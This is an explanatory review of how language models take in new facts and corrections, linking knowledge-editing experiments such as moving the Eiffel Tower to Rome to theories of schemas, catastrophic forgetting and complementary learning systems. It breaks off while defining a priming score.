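# How language models integrate new facts and corrections

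## What can happen when a language model meets a new fact?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and it stores what it has learned about the world in numbers set during training. Some of what it learned was wrong to begin with, and other facts change after training ends, as when a country elects a new government. Developers therefore want ways to give a finished model new facts or replace old ones. It is fairly easy to get the model to repeat a new sentence, but much harder to tell whether the rest of its knowledge now takes that sentence into account. The model may absorb the fact through structures it already has, reorganise those structures, or store the fact apart from them. It may also stop giving the old answer while still retaining the old knowledge.

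### From words to an answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All it does with them is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token that could follow the tokens so far. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

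The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training sets the weights through gradient updates. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, works out which way to change each weight to make that token more probable, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. The procedure doesn't reserve any weight for a single fact, so an update on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower can shift weights that the model also uses to predict text about the Louvre. Learning one thing can therefore change the model's performance on another, an effect known as interference.

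Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token the transformer carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the stream as a shared channel that the components of the model read from and write to. A layer adds to the stream and does not replace it:

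state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention blocks move information between positions in the text, so the numbers at the word "of" can include information from "Eiffel Tower". Feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. They hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and researchers studying factual recall often look for facts there. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026).

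A representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for a word, entity or idea at some point in this process. Researchers usually can't interpret it one number at a time, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many therefore look for directions in the space of these numbers, such as one for "French" and another for "city". Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also discuss the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. If they do, the directions have to overlap a little, which would be one more reason why changing one thing disturbs another.

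### What a fact is, and how it gets in

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A correction keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this notation to build ROME, an early method for changing a fact directly in a model's weights. They found that each edit worked in only one direction, a limit the notation makes easy to overlook. Changing the model's output for prompts about the Space Needle didn't change its output for prompts that start from Seattle, so changing both took two edits. The notation also leaves out a correction's consequences. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome would change its country too, which isn't in the triple.

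A fact can reach a model in four ways. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large and varied body of text, and it picks up facts from that text, often from many sentences that word them differently. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, which may contain only a few phrasings of the fact. Knowledge editing usually doesn't use a training text. Instead, a program computes a targeted change to certain weights so that the model associates the subject with a new object. The prompt, which is the text a user or developer gives the model, is the only route that doesn't change the weights. A fact in the prompt is available to the model as long as it stays there.

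The result also depends on whether the model already has a conflicting answer. It has no stored answer about the cast of a film released after its training, so nothing competes with the new fact, but the model may not connect the film to what it already knows. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities and then added 100 invented ones in the Atlantic. After some fine-tuning runs, the new cities joined the real ones on the model's internal map, but after other runs they lay off it, and the model could not use them properly in other kinds of question.

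A correction, by contrast, conflicts with an answer the model already has and with everything that depends on that answer. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) created datasets for both cases in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. One pairs invented films with invented actors, and another shuffles real casts, so that Keanu Reeves appears in *The Departed* alongside Meryl Streep. When they traced where in the network the fine-tuned model retrieves such facts, the results were similar across the datasets. New facts and corrections therefore don't necessarily differ on every measurement, but an experimenter studying a correction must also check what happens to the old answer.

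### One tower, four outcomes

The false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is a familiar example in this research. False facts suit experiments well because, as Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) note in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, they make it clear that the new answer comes from the intervention and not from earlier training. If the tower were in Rome and everything else stayed where it is, the Tiber would run through the tower's city, the tower would be in Italy, and the Louvre would still be in Paris, though no longer a short way up the river from the tower. The answers in the table follow from the definitions of the outcomes, not from measurements.

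| Outcome | The tower's city | The river in that city | The tower's country | The Louvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Rome | Tiber | Italy | In Paris, far from the tower |
| Reorganisation | Rome | Tiber | Italy | In Paris if the change is orderly; perhaps in Rome if it is not |
| Isolated storage | Rome | Seine | France | In Paris, near the tower |
| Suppression | Rome, or no clear answer | Often still Seine | Often still France | In Paris, often still near the tower |

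In absorption, the model takes in new information through its existing structures, which stay largely unchanged. The psychologist Jean Piaget called the counterpart in children assimilation. The model already connects Rome with Italy and the Tiber. Once the tower's representation leads to Rome, those connections supply related facts, such as the tower's country, that nobody has to teach the model separately.

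Reorganisation changes how existing knowledge is represented, which may not show in the model's answers. A model might represent Paris differently once the city has lost its best-known landmark, yet still answer every question in the table as a model that had absorbed the fact would. Moving one tower gives little cause for reorganisation, since the model can add another sight to Rome. It would be damage if the whole cluster of Parisian sights moved with the tower, because the model would then place the Louvre in Rome too.

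In isolated storage, a model can repeat the new fact, possibly in several wordings, but the knowledge and reasoning that should use the fact don't change. For example, a model trained on the new fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome answers "Rome" when asked which city the tower is in, but still answers "the Seine" when asked which river a visitor sees from it.

In suppression, the model stops expressing old knowledge that is still present inside it. This can accompany isolated storage, but it can also occur without a new fact. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured a clear case in small transformers pretrained on an artificial grammar. They fine-tuned these models on text that left out half of the grammar's rules. The models soon almost stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but their internal representations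 of those rules stayed nearly unchanged for far longer, and they could still interpret the rules in text they were given.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, until it placed the tower in Rome. They compared which features (patterns of activity to which one can attach a meaning) were active on the same prompt before and after the edit. A feature that responds to "Louvre Museum in Paris" was no longer active, and neither was one for the French Revolution. Features for Italy, Caesar and his legions, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy became active. The Italy feature appeared at the tower's name, so the edit affected more than the last word before the answer. This looks like absorption, with the model applying its existing knowledge about Rome to the tower. The Louvre result shows only that a prompt about the tower no longer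 activated that feature, not that the model lost its knowledge of the museum.

However, the method is biased towards that reading. Friedman and Song identified the features with an auxiliary network trained on the unedited model, so they could see little besides old features switching on and off. Anything the edit built from scratch falls into the share of the computation that the auxiliary network fails to reproduce, and that share grew. On a scale where 1 means the network fully reproduces the computation, the score typically fell by about 0.3 across edited prompts, and for the tower it was 0.49 after the edit. The model also may not answer "Italy" when someone asks for the country, even if its features for Italy are active.

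### Tests on the answers

In behavioural tests, paraphrased questions show whether the model still gives the new answer when the wording changes. Questions about implied facts, such as the tower's country, test for the ripple effect, the changes to other facts that should follow logically. Other questions test whether facts that should not change have stayed the same, and the most informative of these are about similar subjects, in this case other sights in Paris.

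Any one of these measures can mislead when used alone. Meng and colleagues tested several ways of inserting false facts into GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and counted how often the model gave the intended answer a higher probability than its rival. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, it did so 100% of the time on the inserted statements and 96.6% of the time on paraphrases. But its accuracy on neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. Limiting how far the weights could move kept that accuracy at 78.6%, but success on paraphrases dropped to 47.9%.

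Tests on neighbours can also miss damage that appears only in certain contexts. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome and found that, once the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called such associations "loud facts". To measure the problem more widely, they put the edited statement before each neighbour question. In GPT-J edited with the ROME method, the share of correct answers fell from 79% to 33%. The test itself causes part of that drop, because the unedited model also fell, from 83% to 63%, but the edit accounts for much of the rest. This spillover resembles the disorderly reorganisation in the table, but it could equally come from the model favouring the new answer too strongly while its old knowledge remains intact.

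Longer texts give the model more room to contradict itself. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), Rosati and colleagues have raters judge whether a passage about the edited subject and another about a related entity are consistent with the new fact and with each other. But consistency may show only that the model can write a plausible continuation, not that it has absorbed the fact. In an example from *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome wrote that Pope Hadrian had established the museum there in 1108. The founder suits the city, but the claim is invented, as was the unedited model's claim that Bernard le Gendre had established the Paris museum in 1308.

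Questions about implied facts need a different check. If a model fails to name the river at the tower's new site, it may have been unable to combine the two steps, from landmark to city and from city to river, even before the edit, when it still placed the tower in Paris. Asking the same two-step question about an unedited landmark would test this.

### Tests on the inside

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a piece of information from another model's representations. In the Eiffel Tower example, one could train a probe to read the city from the representations of many other landmarks, then apply it to "Eiffel Tower". Park did something similar with the invented cities, training a linear probe on the coordinates of 4,000 real ones. The probe located the invented cities fairly accurately when fine-tuning had integrated them, but its errors were nearly ten times as large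 in the runs where integration had failed.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this with an artificial task in which probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task the model had learned. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) discusses another risk: a large probe may learn the task from its own training data, so its accuracy can suggest knowledge that the representation lacks. This is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes, as Belinkov reports in his review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). A failed linear probe does not show that information is absent, because the probe finds only what lies along the directions it has learned. If a tower was built in Paris and later moved, "Paris" should remain readable in its representation,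 so finding it there does not by itself show suppression.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses a representation. The experimenter copies a representation from one run of the model, or one place in it, into another and observes the effect. In the version by Meng and colleagues, the model first processes a normal prompt. It then processes the prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, which makes the right answer less likely. On a third run, the experimenters keep the noise but restore a single internal state from the normal run. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one mid-network state at the last token of the subject's name recovered as much as 8.7 of those points.

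A strong effect of this kind shows that a state matters for the answer, but not how the model computes with it. Barez and colleagues warn that the same information may be in several places. Nief and colleagues add that patching overwrites any information that reached the state earlier, so it can't show whether a component retrieves a fact or only passes it along. They instead transplant parts of the fine-tuned weights into the original model. Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that patching does not reliably identify the best layer to change, so the place where a fact matters may not be the best place to edit it.

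To see whether existing knowledge has shifted as a whole, researchers compare representations before and after training. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Park takes from work by Kornblith and colleagues in 2019. One feeds the same inputs to both models and puts the representations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and each column shifted to an average of zero. In its linear form the measure is

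CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the inputs stand in the same arrangement relative to one another in both models, even if one arrangement is rotated or uniformly enlarged. A marked drop after fine-tuning would point to reorganisation. A value near 1 is weaker evidence against it, because a single tower among thousands of inputs hardly moves the total.

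CKA also doesn't show which knowledge moved. Methods that compare individual features, as Friedman and Song do, can identify what changed, but Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that carries an old feature, and the comparison may then report that feature as new. Current methods cannot distinguish an old feature in a new position, which would suggest reorganisation, from a truly new one, which might be isolated storage.

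## What do theories of human learning and of neural networks predict?

Psychologists began studying when new information fits into old knowledge, and when it changes that knowledge, decades before anyone trained a language model. Their explanation uses the schema, a learned structure of general knowledge through which a person interprets new experience. Researchers who built neural networks in the 1980s came to the problem because their networks lost old knowledge while learning new things. Later work combined the two approaches, which together predict which facts a network will learn quickly and what existing knowledge the learning will damage.

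### Schemas in people

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett brought schemas into the study of memory with his book *Remembering* (1932). He had people read a Native American folk tale and retell it after various intervals. They had taken in the tale, but their versions grew shorter, more conventional and closer to what they already knew. Canoes, for example, became boats. Bartlett concluded that people use a schema to rebuild a story each time they remember it.

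Jean Piaget studied how the structures themselves change. In assimilation, a child treats a new object like a familiar one, as when an infant who can grasp a rattle grasps a spoon the same way. In accommodation, the child changes the structure because the object doesn't fit it, for instance by opening the hand wider for a ball. Equilibration is Piaget's term for balancing the two. A child who keeps meeting cases that an existing structure can't handle loses this balance, and regains it by building a better structure. Piaget thought that both processes take part in nearly all learning, so one new fact may partly fit an existing structure and partly change it.

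Rumelhart and Norman (1976), in *Accretion, Tuning and Restructuring*, described schemas more exactly, as networks of relations containing variables, each with a permitted range and often a default value. Their farming schema has variables for the farmer, the crops, the animals and the machinery. A person who learns that the Stewards have a carrot farm fills in the Stewards as the farmers and carrots as the crop, and assumes a few cows and chickens unless told otherwise. Rumelhart and Norman called this accretion. It leaves the schema unchanged, and the defaults supply assumptions that nobody taught, some of which will be wrong if, for example, the Stewards don't keep cows.

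Tuning adjusts a schema's ranges and defaults but keeps its relations, as when a child who calls every small animal "doggie" gradually applies the word to fewer animals. Restructuring creates a new schema, usually by copying an old one with changes. For example, someone who has never seen a rhombus can work out its shape from the square if told that a rhombus is to a square what a parallelogram is to a rectangle.

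Rumelhart and Norman expected information that fits existing schemas to lead to accretion, a mild discrepancy to tuning, and a larger one to a new schema. But they added that a learner may misread very discrepant material and miss the discrepancy, in which case nothing prompts a new schema. They presented this as an informal sketch and admitted that they knew little about how restructuring happens. The sketch doesn't give a way to calculate how large a discrepancy leads to each outcome.

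### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 sums that involve adding 1 until it had mastered them. They then trained it on the sums that involve adding 2, without showing it the first set again. Within five training trials, its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20%, and after five more it was 1%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes this experiment and reviews the research that followed.

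They also simulated a task that resembles a correction. In experiments that Barnes and Underwood published in 1959, people learned to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives (the A–B list), such as "dax" with "regal". As they learned new adjectives for the same syllables (the A–C list), they forgot the first ones fairly gradually. The network forgot them abruptly, although its input indicated which list was in use, which was enough information to keep the two answers apart.

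Networks forget because both tasks use the same weights, and training on the second task can move those weights to values that are useless for the first. French argued that the amount of forgetting depends largely on how much the representations of old and new items overlap. Researchers reduced forgetting by making fewer units active for each item, but the networks then generalised less well to new examples. Overlap also makes absorption possible, since a model can connect the relocated Eiffel Tower with the Tiber only if the tower now shares some of its representation with other things in Rome.

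A network that gives wrong answers may still hold the old knowledge. Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained networks that seemed to have forgotten everything and found that many recovered the old answers very quickly. Psychologists call this effect savings, and it suggests that much of the old knowledge was still in the weights but suppressed. Later experiments found other networks that had forgotten more completely.

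The contrast with living learners also has exceptions. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (Brashers-Krug, 1995) found that people show catastrophic interference in some conditions of a movement-learning task but not in others. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They switched back to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, so they showed no savings from the original learning. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch between them rapidly. The order of training can therefore matter as much as its content in rats, as it can in networks.

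### A fast store and a slow store

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by using two learning systems. The hippocampus and the structures around it store a new experience quickly. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, changes its connections slowly, which allows it to find what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus then repeatedly reinstates the new memory in the neocortex, interleaved with other experiences, so that the neocortex gradually develops connections that suit both old and new memories.

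Much of the evidence comes from amnesia. After surgeons removed large parts of his hippocampal system, the patient known as HM had great difficulty forming new memories of events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but older ones seemed intact. In some severe cases, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. In experiments, rats and monkeys did better on a memory test when more time had passed between learning and the damage to the hippocampus. Simple decay can't explain this result, so the memory must have changed its form or location in the meantime.

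Brain imaging of adults who had learned new words in their native language gives similar evidence. In *Direct neural evidence for the contrastive roles of the complementary learning systems*, faster naming was associated with more activity in language areas and less in areas for remembering events. This correlation doesn't show that one memory system trains the other. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which unrestricted transfer of memories to the neocortex can harm generalisation. This could explain why the brain seems to transfer only some of them.

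### When new knowledge fits

The 1995 theory suggested that the neocortex could only learn slowly. *Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) describes an apparent exception that Tse and colleagues reported in 2007. Over several weeks, rats learned where in an arena to find each of six flavours of food, each in its own place. They then had a single session with two new flavours in two new places. Within 48 hours, the experimenters damaged the hippocampus of half the animals and gave the rest a sham operation. Both groups later remembered the new pairs equally well, and about as well as the original six.

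The damaged rats could not learn another two pairs, so they still needed the hippocampus to form a memory, even though they no longer needed it to keep the memory two days later. In an unfamiliar arena with six new pairs, healthy rats learned as slowly as they had the first time. The experimenters attributed the fast learning to a schema, the rats' organised knowledge of the first arena.

McClelland replied in 2013 with a simulation. He trained a network that had already learned about eight living things, including a robin and a salmon, on one new item at a time without repeating the old ones. Each new item had two training examples, one for its category and one for what it can do. A "cardinal" had the robin's properties, and a "trout" had the salmon's. The network learned both very quickly, with only slight interference, and correctly inferred properties he hadn't taught, such as the trout's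 fish-like body parts. A "penguin" that was a bird but swam like a fish took much longer to learn and damaged what the network had learned about birds and fish.

The learning rule accounts for the difference. Both facts about the trout push its representation towards the fish, and connections from earlier learning strengthen that push, so the error disappears before the weights shared by all the animals change much. The penguin's two facts push its representation in different directions, so it ends up between bird and fish. The network can then reduce the remaining error only by changing the shared weights, which makes it more likely to classify a salmon as a bird or a robin as an animal that swims.

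The trout also shows that fit differs from predictability. Before training on the new input, the network had no basis for predicting whether it was a fish or a bird, but the answer still fitted what the network had already learned. Experiments on language models therefore can't measure fit only by the probability the model assigns to a new fact.

Both results concern the easiest kind of new knowledge. The cardinal was identical to the robin except for its name. The new food places were right beside old ones, and McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen point out that a rat could have found the food by treating a new flavour as belonging to the old place.

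### The mathematics of fast and slow learning

In 2019, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out how fit affects learning in a deep linear network, where each unit outputs only a weighted sum of its inputs. In the simplest version, one layer of weights connects the items to hidden units, and a second connects the hidden units to the properties. The two layers make the network learn unevenly, in a way that a single layer would not.

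The data form a table with a row for each item, a column for each property, and a 1 wherever the item has the property. Singular value decomposition splits the table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties and has a strength *s*, which is larger when the mode explains more of the variation in the table. For a set of animals and plants, the strongest modes describe what all the animals share and what all the plants share. Weaker modes separate birds from fish, and the weakest separate individual species.

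The network learns each mode at its own pace. Write *a* for how much of a mode it has learned so far. In the simplest case, one weight *w* in each layer carries the mode, so *a* = *w*². A weight changes in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the weight in the other layer. Each therefore grows at the rate *w*(*s* − *a*)/τ, where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate, and the mode grows at the rate

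da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

While *a* is tiny, almost nothing happens. Growth then speeds up, and it stops when *a* reaches *s*. Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is the S-shaped curve

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) + s/a₀ − 1)

and the mode reaches half its final strength at

t½ = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

If two modes of strength 10 and 0.5 both start at 0.001, the strong one reaches half its final strength after (τ/20) · ln 9,999, or about 0.46τ. The weak one needs τ · ln 499, or about 6.21τ, which is 13.5 times as long. The factor 1/*s* alone would make it 20 times as long, but the logarithm reduces the ratio because the weak mode starts closer to its halfway point. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached only 0.3% of its final strength. A network can therefore have learned a general category well while having learned almost nothing about an individual member.

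Earlier learning affects the time through a₀, the mode's starting value. If the weak mode started at 0.1, it would get halfway in about 1.39τ. The relationship between learning time and *s* also varies with the task. In a network that learns to reproduce its own input, the time depends on 1/*s*², and the weak mode in the same example takes about 270 times as long as the strong one.

### The old and new parts of one item

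McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen applied this theory to an item that only partly fits existing knowledge. Their network had learned about eight living things, including a sparrow and a hawk. They added a "sparrowhawk" that was small like the sparrow and fierce like the hawk, and had one feature of its own. Most of its description lay along two modes the network had already learned, one for what animals share and one for what separates birds from fish. But the network needed one new mode to represent all three birds correctly.

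They first trained the network on the sparrowhawk alone. The squared error on the new bird fell from 9 to about 2.5 after the equivalent of a handful of presentations. To find the source of this early gain, they repeated the run with the second layer of weights frozen at first. The network made the same gain without disturbing what it already knew, but its output for the sparrowhawk was the average of the sparrow and the hawk. To remove the rest of the error, it had to change the shared weights. These changes severely damaged its knowledge of the other birds, did milder damage to its knowledge of the fish, and left its knowledge of the plants intact.

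When they interleaved the sparrowhawk with all eight old items, the network eventually learned everything with only mild and temporary interference. The network again learned the familiar part quickly, but despite its prior knowledge of birds, it took as long to learn the new mode as it would have if it had learned all nine items from scratch.

The interleaving didn't have to include every item. Another run presented each of the three birds once per round, the fish a fifth as often and the plants not at all. The result was virtually the same, with 3.4 presentations per round instead of 9. But McClelland and colleagues report that some other datasets and network designs did not allow a similar reduction.

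On this account, a network can immediately absorb the part of a fact that lies along known dimensions, but learning the rest requires some reorganisation. If training stops early, the network will have learned a typical bird under a new name, and it would still get full marks on a test of typical properties alone.

### Predictions for language models

The simplest prediction is that a language model should learn facts that fit its existing knowledge in fewer updates, and with less interference, than facts that combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways. When a model learns about a new subject, it should learn the features that subject shares with others of its kind before the features that are unusual. Experimenters can test this by asking the model about both kinds of feature at intervals during fine-tuning. If the theory holds, the model's mistakes during training should tend to replace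 unusual details with typical ones, just as canoes became boats in Bartlett's retellings.

According to the theory, learning a new fact should interfere mainly with knowledge of similar subjects, and only with those of their properties that conflict with it. This is consistent with the damage to neighbouring facts when Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J. It is harder to explain why an edited model placed Obama's birth in Rome after a mention of the Louvre, since a president and a museum have little in common. However, that model's weights had been edited directly, and the theory describes gradual training.

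Interleaving old material with new should protect old knowledge, and an experiment on a language model that predates today's transformers provides early evidence. Lampinen and McClelland (2017), in *One-Shot and Few-Shot Learning of Word Embeddings*, taught a trained model new words by changing only the weights that represent each new word. With ten training sentences, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose by up to 1%. When they mixed in 100 sentences from the original training text, the largest rise was 0.06%, and the model still predicted unseen sentences containing the new word much better than before. In an analysis without the mixing, however, most of the gain came from predicting where the new word belongs and little from using it to predict the surrounding text, so a model may learn when to produce a word without learning much about what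 follows from it.

The old experiments on savings also suggest a test for suppression. If a fine-tuned model relearns a lost fact much faster than it learns a comparable new one, some of the old knowledge probably survived. The theories offer less guidance on corrections. A correction changes an old item, as the A–C list did, whereas the cardinal, the penguin and the sparrowhawk were all new. The linear-network simulations don't examine what happens to the old answer when an item is changed.

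### Where the analogy breaks down

A language model has no separate fast store in its weights. The prompt resembles the hippocampus in that the model can use a fact there immediately, but nothing replays the fact into the weights unless a developer arranges further training. In *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020) counted the lack of memory beyond a fixed span of text among the main weaknesses of models at the time. Software can now save notes and put them back into the prompt, but this doesn't change the weights. A fact stored in isolation in a model is therefore a poor match for a fresh human memory awaiting consolidation, because no later process will connect it to the model's other knowledge.

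In Piaget's theory, children also learn by acting on the world. An object that rolls away or doesn't fit the hand conflicts with what the child expected, and equilibration depends on such conflicts. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises a model only for mispredicting the tokens in the training text. The model can learn that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome without recalling in the same passage that the tower stands by the Seine, in which case the contradiction produces no error. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a score, is closer to the child's situation, but only if the contradiction affects the score.

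The mathematics also applies to language models only with reservations. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen urge caution in extending results from small linear networks to deeper, nonlinear ones. Their simulations also gave every item its own input unit, which let the network learn the sparrowhawk's typical features without disturbing anything else. A language model builds its representation of "Eiffel Tower" from tokens that it also uses for other towers, so even a fact that fits its existing knowledge perfectly may cause interference.

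## Does it matter whether a new fact fits what the model already knows?

If the theories of schemas and neural networks carry over to language models, a fact that fits existing knowledge should be quick to learn and do little damage to what the model already knows. Most experiments measure only one of these effects. Some measure how readily a model learns a fact and extends it to untaught cases, while others measure spillover, the changes that the fact causes in answers to unrelated questions. The studies also define fit differently. A fact may concern a familiar subject, have a predictable answer or agree with common knowledge, and one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

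### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that models learned unknown facts more slowly during fine-tuning than facts consistent with their knowledge. This comparison reveals little about whether a new fact is easier to learn when it fits what the model knows, because the model already knew the consistent facts and had almost nothing to learn from them.

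For *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) generated short biographies of 50,000 people, each with an invented birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. About a fifth of the people were real celebrities, whose names very likely appeared in the models' pretraining data, and the rest had made-up names. The researchers then continued pretraining four small models on these biographies. Throughout training, the models recalled the invented facts about celebrities more accurately than those about made-up people.

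The result shows that a familiar subject helps, possibly even when the new fact conflicts with an old one, since an invented home city for a real celebrity probably contradicts something the model has learned about that person. One likely reason familiarity helps is that the model already has a distinctive representation of a celebrity's name and can attach another attribute to it. For a made-up person, the model must build a representation from pieces of an unfamiliar name.

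Ou and colleagues also examined how the models' internal pathways changed. A knowledge circuit is the set of attention heads (the separate units within an attention block), feed-forward blocks and connections between them that does most of the work of recalling a given kind of fact. To find one, they estimated how much each connection contributed to the right answer and kept the highest-scoring connections, enough to reach over 70% of the full model's performance. For GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the four models, they kept 8,000 of 32,491 connections. They then measured how evenly the importance was spread:

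H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

Here P(e) is connection *e*'s share of the total score, and H falls as the score becomes concentrated in a few connections. In all four models H fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown began at epoch 7 of 25 in GPT-2 Small (an epoch is one pass through the training text) and at epoch 1 in the two largest models.

Ou and colleagues call the period before the turning point the formation phase. During it, the middle and later layers develop heads that carry information from the person's name to the position where the model produces its answer. In the optimisation phase that follows, the wiring stays fairly stable while earlier layers enrich the representation of the person. To check that the wiring mattered, they took wiring patterns from different moments in GPT-2 Small's training and tested each one, held fixed, throughout training. None improved during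 the formation phase, and by the end of training the patterns from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than those from before it.

The model seems to use much the same pathway for many facts. Ou and colleagues identified some circuits from people who appeared only once in the text and others from people mentioned frequently. Both kinds worked about equally well on the frequently mentioned people, but all the circuits did poorly on people who appeared only once. The researchers infer that the weak point for rare facts is the model's representation of the person, not the pathway that reads it.

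The pathway can still change. More than 60% of the connections in GPT-2 Small's circuits were replaced when the model was trained on a second set of invented biographies. That figure may overstate the reorganisation, because the method for identifying circuits keeps a fixed number of top-ranked connections, and one near the cut-off can drop out after only a small change in its score.

### Which old knowledge supports new knowledge

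A model may recall two kinds of fact equally well but be able to build on only one. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) calls a fact active if it supports learning beyond its own recall, and inert if the model can recall it but not build on it in a given task.

To tell the two apart, they built new relations out of old ones. For example, they started with the relation between places and continents and gave each continent an arbitrary animal, such as the crab for Europe and the zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on sentences about a fictional novel in which Italy's emblem shows a crab. The sentences never mentioned continents or the rule behind the animals. Afterwards, they asked the model for the emblems of places they had left out of training. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can work out "crab" for Munich only by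 using something it already represents about both cities.

Mehri and Schütze expected this to work best when a linear probe could read the old answer, here the continent, from the model before fine-tuning. They call this property Pre-linearity. The probe starts with the representation *h* at the last token of the place's name and reduces it to 16 numbers:

z_k = v_kᵀ(h − μ) / σ_k, for k = 1, …, 16

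In this formula, μ is the average representation, v_k is the direction in which the representations vary *k*-th most, and σ_k is their spread in that direction. The probe then assigns probabilities to the possible answers with softmax(Wz + b), and training adjusts only W and b. Pre-linearity is the probe's accuracy on subjects it hasn't seen, with each answer counting equally, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

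They tested 70 relations on 11 open models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the correlation between Pre-linearity and accuracy on the left-out subjects was between 0.87 and 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Accuracy correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74, with how well the model could recall the old relation. After they adjusted statistically for recall, the number of answers and training subjects in each relation, and how often its subjects occur in pretraining text, the correlation with Pre-linearity was still 0.70 to 0.82.

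The models' mistakes also tended to match the probe's answers. The wrong answer was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. For the original model's three highest-ranked answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. So when a fine-tuned model wrongly gives Munich the zebra, the mistake more likely reflects an error in the linear structure than one the original model would have made when asked for Munich's continent.

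All 11 models learned their training facts perfectly and differed only on subjects they hadn't seen, so this experiment measures how well a model generalises, not how fast it learns. The new relations also followed old categories exactly, which few real facts do. Nobody deliberately changed how linear a relation was, so the correlations don't show that linear structure causes the generalisation. They do show that recall alone is a poor test of whether a piece of knowledge can support new learning.

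### When one text affects many answers

After learning a text, a model can also use a word from it in contexts where it doesn't belong, an effect called priming. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied priming with Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 short texts, most of them written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text ends with one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories that range from true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly jumbled words. Comparing texts with the same keyword separates the effect of the context from the effect of the word.

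Google's PaLM-2 model was trained on a fantasy about hurricanes that ends by linking joy with the colour vermilion. The model then also began to offer vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin, although it had confidently given other colours before the training. For example, it completed a sentence about polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

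Sun and colleagues measured the effect with two ratios. Let *k* be the keyword, C the text before it, and T₁, T₂ and so on a set of test prompts on the same theme, such as the start of a sentence about the colour of sand. The memorisation score shows how much training raised the keyword's probability in its original place:

S_mem = P_after(k | C) / P_before(k | C)

The priming score averages the same ratio over the test prompts:

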